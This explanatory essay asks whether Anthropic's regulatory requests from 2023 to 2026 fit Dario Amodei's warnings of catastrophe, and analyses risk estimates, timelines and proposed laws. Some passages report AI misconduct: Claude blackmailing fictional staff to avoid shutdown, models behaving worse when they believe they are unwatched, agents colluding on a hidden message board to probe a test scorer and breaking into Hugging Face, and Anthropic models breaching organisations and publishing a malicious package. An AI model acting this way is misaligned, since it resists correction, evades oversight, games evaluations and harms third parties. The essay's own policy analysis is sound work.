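# Do Anthropic's policy requests match its leaders' warnings of catastrophe?

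## What Anthropic's leaders say could go wrong, how likely it is and how soon

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, started it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the group was among the first to recognize the scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose. Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* covered a September 2025 event where Amodei appeared on stage with Jack Clark, another co-founder and then the company's head of policy.

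Both men warn in public that the technology their company sells could lead to disaster. Through 2024 and 2025, the company asked governments mostly for rules that would make AI developers disclose what they do, and for few that would stop them from doing it. People disagree about whether those requests fit the warnings, partly because the warnings circulate as percentages without context, and the people who repeat them often attach outcomes that Amodei did not name.

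### The two percentages

Amodei gave the older figure in autumn 2023, when he put the "chance that something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent. The quotation appears in the notes to a podcast episode of 17 October, Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023). It most likely comes from an interview that Logan Bartlett published eleven days earlier, Cartoon Avatars' *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023).

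Those words would cover human extinction, as well as an engineered plague that killed a tenth of the world's people or a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. The quoted sentence also gives no date, so it's unclear whether Amodei meant the next ten years or the whole future of the technology.

The newer figure comes from the Axios AI+ DC Summit on 17 September 2025, where Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", AI slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) defines the term more narrowly, as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he really hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go "really, really well".

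The two numbers add up to 100, which leaves no chance of a middling outcome, so the estimate looks like a rough statement of how seriously Amodei takes the danger rather than the result of a calculation. Extinction is only one of the ways things could go really badly, so his probability of extinction can be no higher than 25 percent and could be far lower. Neither the 2023 statement nor the 2025 one specifies how much lower. There is some basis for reading the 25 percent as a probability of human extinction, because VandeHei asked about doom and, in Axios' account, Amodei didn't spell out what he would count as bad.

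Windows Central's headline has since attached Amodei's 25 percent to job losses and security risks. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set it beside the 10 to 20 percent that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, gives for human extinction. The comparison doesn't show that Amodei is more pessimistic than Hinton, because Hinton's number is for a much narrower event.

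In a June 2026 interview for Bloomberg Originals, Emily Chang told Amodei that he had given a 10 to 25 percent chance of "civilizational collapse". The published summary, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), reports that he reaffirmed the figure, but Chang supplied both the number and the outcome, and Amodei answered without disputing either. He attributed the probability to the nature of the technology and to the many countries and companies that could build it, with new ones ready to fill any gap. He also claimed that Anthropic's actions lower the probability much more than they raise it.

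### The dangers he names

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay on what could go wrong. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a warning of civilization-level damage. Amodei (2026) cautioned readers against taking anything in it as a claim of certainty "or even likelihood", so its list of dangers shouldn't be read as a breakdown of the 25 percent.

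The essay is about what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields that can do anything a person can do at a computer and work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks the reader to imagine such a country appearing in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants who act ten times as fast as anyone else, and lists five things a national security adviser should fear from it.

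The geniuses might have aims of their own, which Amodei calls autonomy risk. He thinks AI systems clearly won't always do as their makers say, since laboratory tests have already produced deception and worse. In one Anthropic experiment, testers told Claude that it faced a shutdown, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from other developers often did the same. He doesn't trust testing before release to catch such behavior, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes tell that it was in a test. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal states so that it no longer believed it was under evaluation, it behaved worse. But Amodei also rejects the argument that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. He denies that this kind of disaster is "even probable, from first principles", but considers it a real risk that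 is hard to address.

This is milder than what many people take the 25 percent to mean. If Amodei thinks an AI takeover is a serious possibility but not the expected result, his 25 percent probably includes a good deal of harm people do to each other with AI.

In the essay, Amodei's greatest fear about misuse is biology. He argues that people have been protected because the skill to make and release a plague and the wish to murder strangers seldom occur in the same person. Those with the skill are typically highly trained virologists with careers to lose, and they rarely want to kill strangers. A sufficiently capable AI model could remove that protection by guiding a disturbed loner who has the wish but not the skill through the process step by step. Amodei thinks that if enough malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, sooner or later one of them would use it.

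He also worries that a government or a company could use the geniuses to seize power. In a later essay he gave the examples of an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse, and surveillance that infers the private details of every citizen's life. The remaining two dangers are economic disruption and the unpredictable effects of very rapid change. Windows Central reported his prediction that up to half of white-collar jobs could vanish within one to five years, with unemployment at 10 to 20 percent. Axios and Chang both limit the job losses to entry-level positions. Losses on that scale would be a severe harm, but the dispute over Anthropic's policy requests is mostly about mass death and a lasting loss of human control.

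By June 2026 Amodei was treating cyber risk as already present. He made this case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay in which he asked for binding tests and a government power to block models. His evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. He told Chang that it had found 271 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. He thought that biological risks might soon follow and that serious autonomy risks might not be far behind. He compared the models of the time to airplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if they are badly designed, but he said that models might become, "perhaps relatively soon", more like weapons-grade nuclear material and threaten humanity itself.

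### Agents in systems they had no permission to enter

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI models that act on their own over many steps) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had given them Hugging Face as a target. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly looking for information on how the test's scorer worked.

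Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations that Anthropic had misconfigured, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

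In January Amodei wrote that much stronger government action would need "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he called for slower AI development and gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective", though he conceded that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The other was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI. He wrote that incidents similar to the attack but less severe had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every developer should act as if the OpenAI incident had been its own.

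He worried about a swarm with the same disposition and greater abilities. He wrote that in 6 to 12 months, agents like that could have the skill to seize the whole internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and more after that if AI kept improving without adequate safeguards.

The July attack is good evidence that agents will cross boundaries without being asked, and that they'll cooperate in large numbers while doing it. It's much weaker evidence about the size of the eventual harm. The break-in did little damage, and Amodei's projection of harm to the whole internet assumes that the agents' skills keep growing at the recent rate and that their misbehavior stays about as bad as it was, despite the work that every lab has started since July to prevent a repeat. He says "could" throughout.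 The 6 to 12 months refer to what a swarm would be able to do, and he gives no probability that one will do it.

### How soon

In 2026, Amodei and Clark have made several forecasts about the timing of different developments. Clark's forecast is about an AI system that builds its own successor with no human involvement, the full form of what the field calls recursive self-improvement. The Decoder reported his odds in May.

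| Stated | By | What would arrive | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | "Decent chance" within 1–2 years, "very strong chance" within the next few |
| May 2026 | Clark | An AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 |
| June 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | Likely, if the scaling laws hold for "a year or two longer" |
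| September 2026 | Amodei | Agents able to take over the internet | 6–12 months |

The June forecast falls between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the September one between March and September 2027. Both are conditional. Amodei's confidence about powerful AI rests on the scaling laws, which he says have more than a decade of evidence behind them, and in January he acknowledged that it could also be considerably further away. His argument for an earlier date is that AI now speeds up AI research. He told Chang that AI was probably adding 20 or 30 percent to productivity, up from 10 to 15 percent a year earlier. This is far short of what Clark was forecasting. At the end of November, the Bulgarian news site Actualno described full recursive self-improvement as not yet possible in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control").

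The dates may matter more than the percentages in deciding what to ask of governments. Amodei wrote in June that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go "from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses". Someone who expects powerful AI in 2045 can ask for disclosure now and for tougher rules later, based on what the disclosures reveal, but someone who expects it by 2028 may get only one law passed before it arrives.

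### A high forecast and a low achievable risk

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to the September essay (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Amodei (2026) objected to the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He wrote that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, what safeguards they add, and whether they are willing "(or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. He said the risks can never be zero, but "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

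At first sight this is hard to square with a 25 percent chance that things go really, really badly. The two statements are answers to different questions, though. One is a forecast of what will happen, given how Amodei expects companies and governments to behave. The other is about what would happen if they behaved well. In symbols, if *q* is the probability that the people in charge make the right choices, then

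P(disaster) = *q* × P(disaster, given right choices) + (1 − *q*) × P(disaster, given wrong choices)

Someone could say "25 percent" in 2025 and "very small, with the right choices" in 2026 without having changed his mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he thinks the risk of disaster is 2 percent if everyone is careful and 40 percent if they aren't, and that there is a 40 percent chance they will be careful. The overall probability is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 40, or a little under 25 percent. Amodei has not published such a breakdown, but his answer to Chang fits it, since he traced the probability to the number of countries and companies in the race.

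The same arithmetic shows why the two claims together make policy matter more. If a good law raised the chance of careful behavior from 40 to 70 percent, the overall risk in the example would fall from about 25 percent to about 13. If the risk were 25 percent whatever anyone did, as in the dice picture, the same law would not reduce it. So a person with Amodei's views has more reason to care about which laws pass than a fatalist has, even one who puts the risk much higher.

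He also can't get to "very small" through Anthropic's conduct alone. In the January essay he wrote that the worst companies can be a danger to everyone even if the best ones have excellent practices, and that he saw legislation as the only solution. The conditional claim doesn't specify how much legislation it takes, or whether a duty to publish safety plans would change *q* much.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts more than he argues that careful building can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. He adds that Amodei has to believe this, because Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models itself and pulling the rest of the industry toward better practices by example would be hard to defend otherwise. Amodei comes close to agreeing that the strategy depends on this belief. He wrote in November that he thinks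 it is possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

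## What Anthropic has asked governments to do, 2023 to 2026

The mildest rule governments can impose on an AI company is a duty to disclose. The company must publish its safety plans and test results and report serious incidents, but it still decides what to build and when to release it. A stricter rule requires it to open its models to independent evaluators, who run their own tests or check its safety work. Outside testing alone lets more people know about a danger, but the company can still release the model after a damning report. A blocking power goes further by letting an agency or court stop or reverse a release after a finding of danger.

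Under a blocking power, a company may go ahead until somebody stops it, but licensing requires it to wait for official approval. A pause is stricter still, because while it lasts no one may train or release more capable models, even a company whose models pass every test.

The ordering is rough. A license granted to every applicant who fills in a form would constrain a company less than a tough agency's blocking power, and a rule that takes effect before training starts is stricter than the same rule at release. Liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm, belongs outside the scale because it applies after the harm has happened. The prospect of a lawsuit may make a company more careful, but the company still decides what to do.

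A rule is light-touch if it requires a company to disclose or report information but lets the company decide whether to build and release a model. Disclosure duties are clearly light-touch, unlike powers to block a model, and mandatory outside testing is a borderline case.

### Mandatory tests: the Senate testimony of July 2023

On 25 July 2023, less than three months before he put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, Amodei testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Most of his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) is about dangers he expected within two to three years. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. It found that the models could supply some of the steps that normally require specialist knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued, Amodei saw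 a substantial risk that they would supply all the missing steps within two to three years.

He recommended that the United States secure the supply chain for AI, from the machines that make chips to the trained models on companies' servers, and hold developers to strict cybersecurity standards. He also recommended that it set up a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models, and that it pay for research on how to test them, because the science was at an early stage.

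The testing regime was Amodei's most demanding proposal. New models, he wrote, "should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests", both during development and before release. Testers would examine a model at regular checkpoints during training, so that the company could deal with a dangerous ability before training went too far. Seven companies, including Anthropic, had just made voluntary commitments at the White House. Amodei wrote that a law could go further by making the tests mandatory for all models and setting standards they must meet before deployment. He told the senators that rules this strict might well cause a substantial slowdown in AI development, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". In his spoken statement, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he added that third parties and national security experts in government should do some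 of the testing.

In 2023, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and auditing that models would have to pass before anyone could use them, which amounts to blocking release by default. He was vaguer about who would declare a model safe. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) oversee the process, but NIST's job is measurement, and he didn't specify whether it would get the power to block models that failed.

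The other two witnesses wanted more. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, asked for licenses for the people and organizations that develop it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also supported licensing and wanted a compulsory recall of any system that broke the rules. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had said at the start that he saw the two parties converging on ideas that included a licensing regime for companies doing high-risk AI development. Amodei did not mention licensing in his opening statement. Still, a senator who listened to him that afternoon would have concluded that he wanted the law to keep dangerous models off the market.

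### Disclosure: the requests of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*. The company urged governments to act within eighteen months, by about April 2026, because the window for preventing the risks was "closing fast". It noted that the share of real-world coding problems AI could solve on one standard test had risen from about 2 percent to 49 percent in a year. It believed the world was now substantially closer to the cyber and weapons dangers it had warned about in 2023.

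Anthropic's request was weaker than the one Amodei had made in 2023. The company modeled it on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023. Under that policy, Anthropic tests its models for certain dangerous abilities and commits to stronger safeguards once a model has them. It wanted the law to require other developers to write and publish similar policies, and to publish risk evaluations for each new generation of models. It also wanted some way to verify what the companies published.

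Anthropic recognized that a developer could comply with a publication rule by declaring very weak safety practices. It therefore also wanted regulation to give developers a reason to write good policies, and it listed some ways to do that. Regulators could name the dangers a policy must address and leave the details to the developer, or they could specify the standards a policy must meet. They could also compare companies' policies and hold to account any company that fell obviously below the rest. Anthropic said it was uncertain about the exact mechanism. Specified standards would have gone beyond disclosure, but the company offered them only as a possibility, and none of its listed options included a power to stop a release.

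Anthropic wanted any rules to be "as surgical as possible", with a large reduction in catastrophic risk for a small compliance cost. California had just failed to enact SB 1047, a safety bill. Anthropic later summarized its position on that bill as "positive overall". The company now preferred a federal law, which it said could preempt state laws, with state laws as a backstop if Congress was too slow.

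The backstop came under threat in 2025, when the Senate put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's policy bill. Amodei attacked the moratorium in a New York Times essay on 5 June, arguing that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he urged lawmakers to write transparency rules for AI companies instead. These would require developers to publish their testing policies and safety measures, according to Fast Feed's *In 10 years, all bets are off*, which summarizes Ars Technica's coverage.

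His opposition to the moratorium kept tough state laws possible, which matters a lot to someone who thinks powerful AI may arrive within a few years. But the rule he wanted from Congress was still a disclosure rule.

A month later, on 7 July, the company worked out the details in Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The rules would apply only to the largest developers. As examples of a threshold, Anthropic suggested annual revenue of around $100 million, or annual spending of around $1 billion on research and development or on capital investment. A company above the line would have to:

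- write a plan for assessing and reducing unreasonable risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harm from AI systems acting on aims their makers didn't intend
- publish the plan and certify that it was following it
- publish a system card, a summary of its tests and their results, when it released a model

Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic reasoned that a clear legal violation would trigger existing whistleblower protections and let enforcers focus on companies that had deliberately misbehaved.

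This was milder than the proposal Anthropic had made nine months earlier, in October. Anthropic had then wanted some way to verify companies' claims, but now it wanted companies to certify themselves. It had also dropped most of the measures meant to make companies' plans good. It mentioned minimum standards, but said they should start out flexible and lightweight. A company with a weak plan could probably have complied with the law just by following that plan, which was the problem Anthropic had identified in October.

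Anthropic openly acknowledged that its proposed rules were light. It argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because testing methods went out of date within months, and it presented the rules as an interim step while industry and governments worked out something better. The proposal had one clear advantage over the voluntary practice of the time, which was that companies already publishing safety plans would no longer be able to stop when their models became more powerful.

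Anthropic later supported disclosure laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). In June 2026, Amodei explained why the company had chosen to focus on transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, it was clear that AI might become dangerous, but much less clear how, or how to test for the danger. He argued that a law written too early might have imposed pointless requirements on companies and missed the real risks, while disclosure would produce the evidence for better laws later. He conceded that such measures were "not enough", but wrote that they had "felt like all that was possible".

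The explanation leaves out his own Senate testimony from July 2023, the middle of the period he was describing. He asked then for mandatory tests that a model must pass, and told the senators that the science of testing was immature. He concluded that the government should pay for better science and require the tests. By 2025, Anthropic was giving the immaturity of the science as its reason for not requiring them.

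### Testing and a power to block: the Advanced AI Framework

In the same June essay, Amodei wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI". He wanted lawmakers to model it on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A frontier AI model, like an airplane, would have to go through technical testing and auditing, and the government would block or reverse its release if it fell short of high safety standards.

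Anthropic (2026) published the details alongside the essay as the Advanced AI Framework. The company aimed it mainly at the US federal government and said it was more confident about some parts than others. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* called it more aggressive than the framework on jobs and the economy that Anthropic released with it.

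Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) to train, and only if those developers either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would therefore not be covered. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem. It said that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall and that lawmakers might later want a threshold based on what a model can do. It wanted a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

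The duties concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, the loss of human control over AI, and AI-run research that could speed up the other three. The 2025 proposal did not list cyberattacks or automated research among the risks a plan had to cover. It did include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are not on the 2026 list.

Anthropic has asked governments to require developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and certify once a year that they have done so. Developers would also publish a system card with each major release and, at least every six months, a report on the risk remaining after their safeguards. These reports would have to cover models used only internally if those were substantially riskier than the ones offered to customers.

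They would also have 15 days to tell the agency about a critical safety incident. Anthropic listed four kinds: theft of or malicious tampering with a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model), harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception by a model against its own developer that subverts the developer's controls and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it wouldn't count. It isn't obvious that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have met this definition. Because the attack did so little harm, OpenAI would have had to report it only if its agents' behavior counted as deceiving OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

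**Independent evaluation.** Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough", although its own proposal a year earlier had relied on it. Each developer would have to start working regularly with at least one qualified outside evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the company's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's risk estimate.

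To keep developers from shopping around for the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones to developers at random. It also suggested exploring licenses for evaluators. Unlike Bengio's 2023 idea, this would not require developers themselves to have a license.

**Security.** Developers would have to protect their models, and the systems they use to build them, from outside attackers and insiders. They would also have to hire people to attack their defenses, tell the agency what those people found, and watch for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copycat model on the original's outputs.

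Whatever else lawmakers decided, Anthropic recommended civil penalties for developers that skipped an evaluation, published no safety framework or failed to report an incident. The penalties would rise with repeated violations and scale with the developer's worldwide revenue. Anthropic was less sure how to stop a dangerous model. It wrote that there should ultimately be a way to do so, but that there was much room for debate about how, and it laid out options.

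In the central option, an agency would read the published reports and the evaluator's review to look for violations. These could include skipping a required report, hiring an evaluator who was unqualified or had a stake in the result, or giving the evaluator too little time or access. The agency could also find a violation if the risk assessment showed a significant risk of catastrophic harm even with the safeguards running. It could then seek a fine, or a ban on releasing further models until the company corrected the violation. In extreme cases it could make the company restrict a model already in use.

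Anthropic also offered lawmakers ways to limit this power. They could require the agency to go to court for each remedy, with a faster procedure for imminent danger. They could also allow it to act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. Lawmakers could combine these features, and could begin with "a lighter-touch model" and tighten it later. If they adopted every limit, an agency that believed a model was dangerous couldn't act as long as the company had completed the required paperwork and a competent evaluator disagreed with the agency. The system would then depend on the quality of the evaluators, and Anthropic admitted that a mature evaluation industry didn't exist yet.

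The aviation comparison doesn't fully fit the framework. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's certificate before an airline can fly passengers in a new type of airplane. Under the framework, a company could release a model first, and the agency would step in if somebody found a violation. In this respect Anthropic was asking for less in June 2026 than Amodei had in 2023, when he wanted models to pass tests before anyone could use them. In most other respects it was asking for far more, because his 2023 testimony had not proposed penalties, deadlines, incident reports or a procedure for taking a model off the market.

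The second half of the framework covers how society can withstand attacks, whether or not they involve a regulated company's model. Anthropic wanted governments to make DNA synthesis firms check orders for dangerous sequences, build monitoring systems that can detect unknown diseases, and stockpile respirators for essential workers. It also wanted them to pay for security fixes in the old and open-source software that critical infrastructure runs on. Hardly any of this would constrain AI developers, but it fits the fears in Amodei's essays, because a plague designed with the help of a stolen or foreign model would be as deadly as one designed with Claude.

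Amodei wrote that if models reached the stage he likened to nuclear material, "we may need more aggressive regulatory measures" than these. He gave severe biological risk as an example, because an attacker with a pathogen has a larger advantage over defenders than a hacker does. But he thought it would be a mistake for regulation to get ahead of the dangers already emerging.

### Five principles for November 2026

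After the summer's break-ins, Amodei's requests turned to the speed of AI development. In September he proposed that companies give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. On 30 November he outlined legislation for the domestic proposals. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, noted that the outline came as Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January.

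As press reports describe them, the principles are:

1. **Risk assessment:** companies assess the dangers of a powerful model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
2. **Testing and auditing:** government bodies or licensed third parties test models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** outside experts work inside the companies with employee-like access and check their safety claims.
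4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement:** a new frontier model waits 60 to 90 days before it can help build its successor.
5. **Pacing the frontier:** companies may not train or deploy ever more capable models unless their safeguards keep up.

The list comes from Common Dreams, Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report whose title means "The head of Anthropic proposes limits on model training".

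The June framework would have let an agency block the deployment of a model. According to InfoCom, the November outline would also let the government block training when a model's abilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safety and security. This is the biggest change since June, and it matters for the risk of losing control because a company could use a dangerous model in its own research without releasing it. The licenses in the outline are again for the testers, and Amodei rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

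His position on state laws had shifted too. In 2024 Anthropic was content for a federal law to override them. In June 2026 it accepted preemption only if Congress passed a rigorous regime, and only in the areas that regime covered. By November Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the leading AI bill in the House, had already called on 19 November for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones.

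Two requests have stayed fairly constant. Since his 2023 testimony, Amodei has wanted to keep advanced chips and the machines that make them away from America's adversaries. He argued then that a secure supply chain would give the country "breathing room" to impose strict rules on its own companies, and he made nearly the same argument in November 2026. Export controls fall outside the scale of rules for AI developers because they restrict chip sellers and foreign buyers, but they are the strictest thing Anthropic asked for in its transparency years. The second request is more modest: in both of its 2026 proposals, the company wanted ordinary liability to continue even for developers who comply with the new rules.

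The table sets the public requests side by side. It leaves out a private draft bill that leaked in October 2026.

| Date | What Anthropic or Amodei asked for | What a company could still decide alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Mandatory tests during training and before release, with standards a model must meet | How to build a model and how to make it pass |
| October 2024 | Published safety policies and risk evaluations, some way to verify them, incentives to write good ones | Whether to train and release; mostly, how strict its policy should be |
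| June 2025 | No ten-year freeze on state AI laws; federal transparency rules | Whether to train and release, unless a state legislated otherwise |
| July 2025 | Published safety plan, self-certification, system cards, a ban on false statements | Whether to train and release, and how strict its plan should be |
| June 2026 | Independent evaluation, security duties, incident reports within 15 days, a power to block or deter deployment | Whether to train, and whether to release in the first place, at the risk of a later order to stop |
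| September 2026 | Embedded evaluators, joint control of the pace by governments and industry, coordination with China | It would depend on how governments set the pace |
| November 2026 | The five principles, with federal law as a floor | What to build and how, as long as its models pass the tests and its safeguards keep up |

"Light-touch" is a fair description of what Anthropic publicly asked for in 2024 and 2025. The only real doubt is about October 2024, when the company was willing to consider standards for safety policies but didn't commit to them. The label doesn't fit the 2023 testimony or Anthropic's public requests since June 2026, when the company began asking for governments to be able to stop a model that its developer had chosen to release.

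## The case that the requests are too weak for the stated risk

Critics who think Anthropic asks for too little don't have to settle whether its warnings are true. They can take the warnings as given and ask what a person who believed them would want from governments. For the years 2024 and 2025, the strongest version of their argument has four premises:

1. AI has a 10 to 25 percent chance of going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization, as Amodei has said.
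2. Systems that could cause such a catastrophe may exist within a few years, so lawmakers may have time for only one attempt at preventing it.
3. A duty to disclose doesn't prevent it, because a company can publish an honest report on a dangerous model and release the model anyway.
4. Anyone who believed all this, and wanted to avoid the catastrophe, would ask for rules that stop companies from building or releasing dangerous models.

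Anthropic asked for disclosure rules. The critics conclude that its leaders either don't believe what they say or don't act on it.

Mowshowitz came close to this argument in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his review of Amodei's January 2026 essay. He liked much of the essay and found it consistent with Amodei's earlier statements, but complained that it lacked stronger calls to action. In his paraphrase, AI might kill everyone and people should take that seriously, but they shouldn't speak too plainly about it or ask for anything too costly. Anthropic could fix such a mismatch by toning down its warnings, but these critics want it to ask for more instead.

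### What the percentages mean in lives

If Amodei's catastrophe meant that all of the world's approximately 8 billion people died, his 10 to 25 percent would give an expected toll of 0.8 to 2 billion deaths. That figure is an average that includes the more likely futures in which nobody dies. A law that could remove a risk of that size would be worth almost any cost to the AI industry.

But Amodei's words also cover lesser outcomes, and the toll falls quickly with them.

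| What "very badly" means | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths at 10 percent | Expected deaths at 25 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone dies | 8 billion | 800 million | 2 billion |
| A plague kills a tenth of humanity | 800 million | 80 million | 200 million |
| An attack kills 10 million people | 10 million | 1 million | 2.5 million |
| A permanent dictatorship takes over without mass killing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

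A permanent dictatorship would be a terrible loss even if it killed nobody, so deaths are only a partial measure of what Amodei fears.

Amodei's 25 percent presumably mixes several of these outcomes. To use invented numbers, it might consist of 1 percentage point for extinction, 4 for a plague that kills a tenth of humanity and 20 for disasters without mass death. The expected toll would then be 80 million deaths from extinction plus 32 million from the plague, or 112 million. Extinction is the least likely of these outcomes but accounts for most of the expected deaths, so the toll depends mainly on the probability of extinction, which Amodei hasn't published.

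Some of his colleagues have been more specific. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was greater than 10 percent. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes him and Samuel Marks, who works on safety at the company and wrote that more senior employees at AI developers are generally more worried. Ben Mann, another co-founder of Anthropic, was less alarmed in a July 2025 podcast interview, putting the chance of extinction or an extremely bad outcome between 0 and 10 percent.

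So people at Anthropic disagree about the risk, and it would be wrong to treat 25 percent as the company's estimate of the chance of extinction. But even a 1 percent chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so the disagreement weakens the first premise less than it might seem to. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* recalls the 2023 open letter in which hundreds of scientists and technology leaders urged the world to treat extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war or pandemics. Amodei signed it. Governments don't rely on published reports to control nuclear material, so critics can fairly ask why he wanted Congress to rely on them for AI.

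Amodei himself made a comparison with airplanes in June 2026. The FAA's guidance for designers of large airliners accepts a fault that would destroy the aircraft only if its probability is around one in a billion per flight hour, or lower. Amodei gave no period for his estimate, but if it covers ten years, or about 88,000 hours, it implies 1.2 to 3.3 catastrophes per million hours, which is 1,200 to 3,300 times the limit for an airliner fault. If it covers a century, the rate is still 120 to 330 times the limit.

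However, the limit applies to each fault separately. If a large airplane has a hundred faults that could destroy it, the total allowed risk for the airplane is about one in ten million, and the ten-year gap shrinks to a factor of between 12 and 33. But a crash kills a few hundred people at most, and the FAA wants worse faults to be rarer. A regulator who applied that reasoning to the death of millions would set a limit far below one in a billion.

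The comparison shows how far Amodei's stated risk lies outside what regulators tolerate elsewhere, but it doesn't by itself mean he should have asked for a limit like this. Airlines reached such low rates through decades of crash investigations and engineering data, and nobody can show that a new kind of AI model's risk is as low as one in a billion. Amodei also used the comparison only to describe the kind of agency he wanted, and he never proposed an acceptable failure rate.

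### Why a published report may not be enough

The case for urgency comes largely from people inside the industry. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that he feared policymakers' early actions were at least a year behind the technology. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September. Common Dreams reported that he told CNN the danger could increase dramatically as soon as 2027 or 2028, once AI systems can do AI research themselves.

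These are forecasts, and the second premise would fail if powerful AI took much longer to arrive, as Amodei concedes it might. But delaying useful products by passing a strict law too early would be better than passing one after a catastrophe, when it could no longer prevent the harm.

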